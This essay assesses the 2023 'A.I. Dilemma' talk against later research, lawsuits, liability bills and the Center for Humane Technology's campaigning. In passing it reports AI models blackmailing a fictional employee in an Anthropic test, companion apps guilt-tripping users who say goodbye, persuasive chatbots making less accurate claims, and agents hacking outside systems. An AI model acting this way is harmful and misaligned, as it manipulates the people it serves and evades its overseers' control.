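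The speakers' most unsettling example was theory of mind, the ability to work out what somebody else is thinking. They said GPT had reached the "strategy level" of a nine-year-old by November 2022. That age matches the one in an early 2023 paper by the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who gave models false-belief tasks. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what a person who reads the label but can't see inside will believe the bag contains.

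In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent. The person could now see the popcorn, but the model still predicted that they would believe the bag held chocolate. Kosinski then made his test stricter by adding versions in which the person's belief was true and requiring a model to get all eight versions of a task right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), he reports that the November 2022 model solved only 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old.

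The talk greatly overstated what the model could reliably do, although the trend was real. James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs and indirect requests but did worse at recognising a faux pas. Even a perfect score would not establish a "strategy level", because predicting a character's belief in a short story is much easier than using a person's beliefs to manipulate them over weeks.

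Harris and Raskin also said that these models had "silently taught themselves" research-grade chemistry, and that OpenAI had so given the public help with making a chemical weapon. In late March 2023, days after the podcast came out, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut posted that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry and had done so. Mitchell told him that every sentence of his description was incorrect. Murphy cited no source, but his post resembles the talk closely enough that he may have got the idea there, perhaps at second hand.

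The researchers answered that a language model does not choose what to study. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, including some about chemistry, and it picks up some chemistry by learning to predict that text. "Taught itself" makes this ordinary result of training sound deliberate and secret. The speakers' claim that a company may release a model without knowing everything it has learned is better supported.

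Testers can look for particular dangers, however, and before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside experts test whether it would help with chemical weapons. The companies took the risk more seriously as models improved. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons.

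### Faster than the forecasters

The talk was more accurate about the speed of progress. Raskin described a 2021 forecasting contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to solve 52% of a set of competition mathematics problems within four years. AI passed 50% in less than a year. He added that AI would probably reach 100% in 2023, which was too early by a year or more.

Giansiracusa warned that progress might plateau, because growth that looks exponential often levels off and companies were running out of human text to train on. That was reasonable in 2023, but there has been no sign of a plateau in mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in autumn 2023 thought AI was 22 years from proving publishable theorems and 27 from solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of manuscripts alongside its announcement *Sharing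 AI progress in mathematics* (cited in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*), so the first forecast already looks much too slow.

Raskin's slogan that "AI makes stronger AI" had little support at the time, and he admitted that nobody had fully applied the model he cited, which speeds up code, to itself. By the summer of 2025 the idea worried many leading researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, and 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could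 be close to automating AI research, and progress could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

Raskin was therefore early to a concern that many people in the field now share. It is less clear whether the result will be the "double exponential" he predicted, because automating part of the research speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would go only about 1.33 times as fast (1 divided by 0.75). But the gain grows quickly as the human share shrinks, and at 90% automation the research would go ten times as fast.

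### The last human election

Raskin told his audience that 2024 would be "the last human election". He meant that people would still stand for office, but whoever had the most computing power would win by using bots that build relationships with voters over years. The essay moved the date to 2028 and said only that this might happen. Giansiracusa answered "Nope", writing that campaigns had used data and algorithms since at least 2008 and would have fancier ones in 2028.

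The 2024 elections can't settle this, since both versions are about what happens afterwards. They do count against a related claim, that 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that half of the examples weren't intended to deceive. For the deceptive half, similar fakes would have been cheap to make without AI. Some people did try to mislead voters. In January 2024, for example, robocalls used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in the primary. But voters and reporters could generally still find out what was genuine.

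Persuasion is closer to what Raskin had in mind, and researchers have now tested it on people. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They reported the results in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had measured for television-style adverts. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

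Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They also tried to make the models more persuasive, so the study is the closest thing to a test of Raskin's AlphaPersuade, although the models learned from conversations with people rather than by playing against copies of themselves. This extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. A model optimised in every way the researchers tried moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

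These are large effects for a short conversation. They weaken Giansiracusa's objection that a chatbot can't manipulate people because it never learns how its words affect them, since a developer can measure those effects and train the model on them. But the results don't fit the talk's account very well either. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little, and the models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, which became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Participants were also paid to have the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to talk to its chatbot while its opponents tried to do the same. Nobody in these experiments had been talking to the chatbot for years, so the slow friendship that Raskin feared is still untested.

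The midterms of November 2026 are too recent for studies that could separate AI's effect from everything else. Campaigns had begun using AI openly well before the election. In October 2025 the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video targeting Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. People chose him as the target and picked a quotation he had given to a reporter for a written article, then used AI to generate his face and voice saying it.

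## The Center's AI campaigning from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Harris and Raskin mostly tried to persuade people who already had power over AI. Since then the Center for Humane Technology has focused more on changing the law, supporting lawsuits against chatbot makers, and winning over the public.

### Access in 2023

On 20 June 2023 President Joe Biden met a group of AI experts at a San Francisco hotel. Boak (2023), in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs to debate the future*, listed Harris among the eight guests Biden was due to see, and Local 10's *In San Francisco, Biden talks with tech leaders about risks and promises* (2023) confirmed afterwards that they had met. Biden (2023), in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, made Harris's favourite comparison, saying that social media had already shown the harm that powerful technology can do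 without safeguards. According to the transcript, he said this in his opening remarks, before the reporters left and the experts spoke, so he can't have picked it up from Harris at the meeting.

That September the Senate began a series of closed-door meetings called AI Insight Forums. The Senate AI Working Group lists Harris and Raskin among the 31 participants in the first, alongside Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. In *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*, an episode of their podcast, Harris, Barcay and Raskin described criticising Meta's language model in front of Zuckerberg. Everyone at the forum agreed that government should encourage innovation and set guardrails, a position too general to credit to any one guest. Neither Harris nor Raskin is listed for the later forums on liability and on guarding against AI risks, the two closest to their cause.

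So the two men had access to senior politicians within months of the talk, but these records don't show that they changed anyone's mind.

### Making developers pay

The Center published its main legal proposal, the Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use, in 2024. According to the Center's *Policy in Action*, the law would treat AI as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Developers would be liable for harm caused by an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. They would also have to meet standards for managing risk, and in return would get limited protection from liability.

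The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* puts most of the liability on the developers of the riskiest systems. Its reasons come from the economics of law, where the usual argument is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. A developer can fix a fault in its model once for all the apps that use it.

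An example with invented figures shows how this would change the incentive to rush. Suppose a company that releases a chatbot without enough testing has a 10% chance of having to pay $400 million in damages, an expected cost of $40 million. If testing cuts the chance to 4%, the expected cost falls to $16 million. The expected saving is $24 million, so the company will wait if the delay costs less than that. Now suppose a company that meets the standards has to pay only half the damages. Its expected cost after testing falls to $8 million and the saving rises to $32 million, so it will accept a longer delay.

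The protection therefore strengthens the incentive to test, but injured people would collect half as much. It also works only if the standards make chatbots safer, and a company might comply with them without improving its chatbot.

Liability has an advantage over the 2023 request to slow public deployment because nobody has to decide beforehand how much proof of safety is enough. The company makes that judgement, and a court can punish it for a bad one. The drawback is that somebody has to be hurt first and then prove what caused the injury. A family can sue over a death, but it is hard to see who would sue over the breakdown of public conversation that the essay warned of, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

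### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to seem human and to keep a child talking, and had not adequately warned parents. The Center for Humane Technology's *Here’s Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* says the Center worked on the case. The Center played a supporting role, since Garcia's lawyers came from two other organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project.

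Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words because users have a right to hear them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. She let most of the claims go ahead, including product liability claims about the app's design. This was a success in court for the Center's theory, though a judge at that stage has to assume that the allegations are true.

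In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the app's design had contributed to Sewell's death.

The Center also worked on the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege, among other things, that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into about a week to launch GPT-4o, the model he used, a day before a Google event. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said he had misused it. If the parents can prove their account of the launch, it will be stronger evidence of a race to deploy than anything Harris had in 2023.

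### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025 Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified about their sons to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. At the hearing Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, previewed a bill that he introduced later that month with Josh Hawley, a Republican. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* gives the bill's purpose as making safety a priority in design, rather than "a secondary concern behind deploying the product to the market as quickly as possible", which resembles Harris's own argument.

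The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products nationwide. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold. The bill is close to the Center's framework but leaves more to the courts. The Center wanted standards and a reward for meeting them, whereas the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, does not prescribe the steps a company must take when developing a system.

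The Center for Humane Technology calls itself one of the earliest voices for AI liability and reports a shift in the debate, but it is unclear how much the Center contributed to that shift. As evidence of the shift, it quotes witnesses at a 2024 Senate hearing, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who recommended clarifying liability. The quoted passages don't mention the Center. In the talk, Raskin had credited the idea of liability to other people, and the Future of Life Institute asked for liability in the same month.

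The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* welcomes the bill but does not claim that the Center drafted it. The senators' announcement lists twelve endorsers, including both organisations that represented Garcia but not the Center. The clearest way the Center may have influenced Congress is therefore through the lawsuits, because two of the parents whose cases it supported told senators what had happened to their children.

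WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* records that the bill went to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced. By the end of August 2026 it had three cosponsors and no recorded votes. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. A narrower bill, which would require age checks for chatbots, has moved faster. Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* shows that the committee approved it in April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate.

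Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* raises the objection most relevant to the incentive to rush. It values OpenAI at $500 billion and argues that an occasional lawsuit over a death would be a nuisance to OpenAI but could shut down a small team that had published an open-source model and had little control over how others used it. If so, the law would do least to slow the companies that Harris and Raskin were worried about.

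Part of the reply is that the bill allows class actions and suits by state attorneys general, as well as suits by families. In a suit by New Mexico's attorney general, Meta has to pay $942 million unless it wins on appeal. That is more than a nuisance, although less than 0.2% of $500 billion. The bill also limits strict liability where someone else has made a major unauthorised change to the system. This helps the small team only in some cases, since a person can misuse an open model without changing it.

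Other critics doubt that AI needs a special law. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether a biased manager or an algorithm made the decision, and that the law already covers it. The Garcia ruling gives this some support. The Center had written that consumers have "no meaningful legal recourse", but a judge allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed under existing law. That was a provisional ruling by one trial judge, however, and another could decide differently. A federal statute would at least spare the next family from having to argue that existing law covers their claims. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* warns that strict liability would have discouraged the experiments behind AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That seems unlikely, since scientists use AlphaFold in laboratories,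 where it has little chance of injuring a consumer.

The bill has stalled, but its central idea has spread. A broader AI bill includes the same four grounds for suing, and AlterNet's *'Make users numb'* reports objections to it from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley called AI agents "a product" at a hearing on 30 September 2026 about agents that had hacked outside systems. He and Chris Murphy, the senator who once posted that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry, then introduced a bill on liability for such attacks (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later a House Democrat, Lori Trahan, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

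Senate negotiators were also discussing a general duty of care for AI companies, but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would override state AI laws. The Center would face an awkward choice, because it wants federal rules but most of its encouragement has come from the states.

### Testing the race to intimacy

The lawsuits show that a few teenagers became very attached to chatbots before they died, but these cases can't establish how common such attachment is or whether it comes from the race among chatbot makers that Harris and Raskin predicted.

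Use of AI companions has grown. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. About a third found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends.

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages and found that only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. But people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so 1.9% is nearly 50 million a day. The study also left out users who gave their age as under 18, the group Harris and Raskin worried about most.

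There is good evidence that some companies design chatbots to foster emotional attachment. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye, companion apps replied manipulatively in more than a third of cases, for example with guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. One app in the study, designed for mental wellness, never did this, so developers can avoid it. A leaked Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". NCOSE (2025), a campaign group against sexual exploitation, cited those words in support of the AI LEAD Act.

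The motive is less simple than it was for social media. Social media companies earn more from adverts the longer someone scrolls, but a chatbot with a flat monthly fee costs more to run the longer someone talks. The Center's explanation is that intimate conversations supply data for better models. That may be part of it, and companies also want subscribers who would be sorry to leave. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested so strongly that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers, a small-scale example of entanglement. OpenAI has since begun showing adverts in ChatGPT, which also gives it more of the motive that social media companies had.

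It is harder to say whether companion chatbots do widespread harm. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialised less with people. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more.

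The forecast predicted the behavior of companion apps well, and that of chatbots in general rather less well. The trend it described also looks easier to interrupt than Harris and Raskin implied. In November 2025, with several families suing it, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. The company gave up some of its most devoted customers even though its competitors kept theirs, which is roughly what the Center for Humane Technology hopes liability will lead companies to do. The Center's *Preserving What Makes Us Human* goes further and calls for a ban on "dangerous and deceptive" human-like design, though a law would have to define which friendly chatbots count as deceptive.

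### From a talk to a movement

Harris addressed a much wider audience in his April 2025 TED talk than at the San Francisco meeting. He said that giving everyone powerful AI without responsibility would lead to chaos, while confining it to a few companies or governments would lead to dystopia. He wanted a "narrow path" between the two, on which power comes with responsibility. His suggestions included product liability and limits on AI companions for children.

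The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, interviews AI executives, enthusiasts and critics while he waits for the birth of his child. Harris, who had wanted a modern equivalent of *The Day After*, approached the producers after ChatGPT came out. The producers decided to make a film about AI after watching "The A.I. Dilemma".

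Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had attacked the talk, criticized the film for similar reasons. In Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, she argues that Roher gives extreme predictions the same standing as expert knowledge and lets Harris pose as a moderate. She points out that the Center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for AI policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction. Viewers had good reason to want to know about the grant, though it doesn't make Harris wrong.

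Weiss-Blatt's strongest example is an Anthropic experiment in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. Jeffrey Ladish, whom she links to the Center, tells Roher that the model learned to do this on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure to get that result. Ladish is right that nobody trained the model specifically to blackmail people, but leaving out the set-up makes the behaviour sound spontaneous, much as the phrase "taught itself" did when applied to chemistry in 2023. Weiss-Blatt is less convincing when she rejects the claim that a sandwich is more regulated than AI. General laws do apply to AI, as she says, but the comparison was presumably about rules a seller must meet before selling anything.

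Weiss-Blatt acknowledges that other reviewers praised the film as timely, energetic and wide-ranging. Many shared her complaint that Roher challenged his guests too little. One reviewer she quotes called him a fantastic storyteller who "treats his subjects too gently".

The film ends with Harris's call to action and a code that viewers can scan. The Center followed it in April with a report called the AI Roadmap and a campaign called the Human Movement. In the podcast that launched the report, Harris and Raskin asked Americans to question candidates about AI before the midterm elections. They said the movement also included turning a phone's screen grey, boycotting ChatGPT and smiling at a baby on a plane. Such a broad definition makes the movement easy to join, but it is nearly impossible to tell whether the movement has achieved anything.

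The Roadmap is more definite. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* has seven principles:

1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
2. They owe the public a duty of care.
3. Their designs should centre on human well-being.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work and dignity.
5. Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
6. Countries should agree on limits.
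7. Society should balance the power that AI brings.

The first principle keeps the core of the 2023 request. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page states it as "the burden of proof belongs to the builder" and still makes the comparisons with medicine and aircraft. The second makes liability one of the Center's own central demands. The third responds to the race to intimacy. The Center's demands now also cover work, and it wants AI companies to help pay for retraining. It also makes separate demands about rights over personal data and the concentration of power.

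None of the Roadmap's seven principles calls for companies to slow public release, though independent testing before release would probably delay some products. The call for testing is easier to defend than the talk's call for slower release, because a company that tests quickly and well wouldn't have to wait any longer. The Roadmap goes further than the talk in its sixth principle, which calls for limits on how countries and companies build AI as well as on how they use it.

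This fits a change in what worries Harris. In 2023 he left the subject of loss of control to other people. By September 2026 he was on Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026), discussing calls for restraint and safety tests that had gone wrong. The interview was recorded shortly before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

In October he told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that the race will change once people fear everyone losing more than they fear losing to a rival. That fear would slow a company only if it believed that rushing could ruin it even while its competitors waited. A company that expects disaster only if everybody rushes can still gain by rushing while the others wait.
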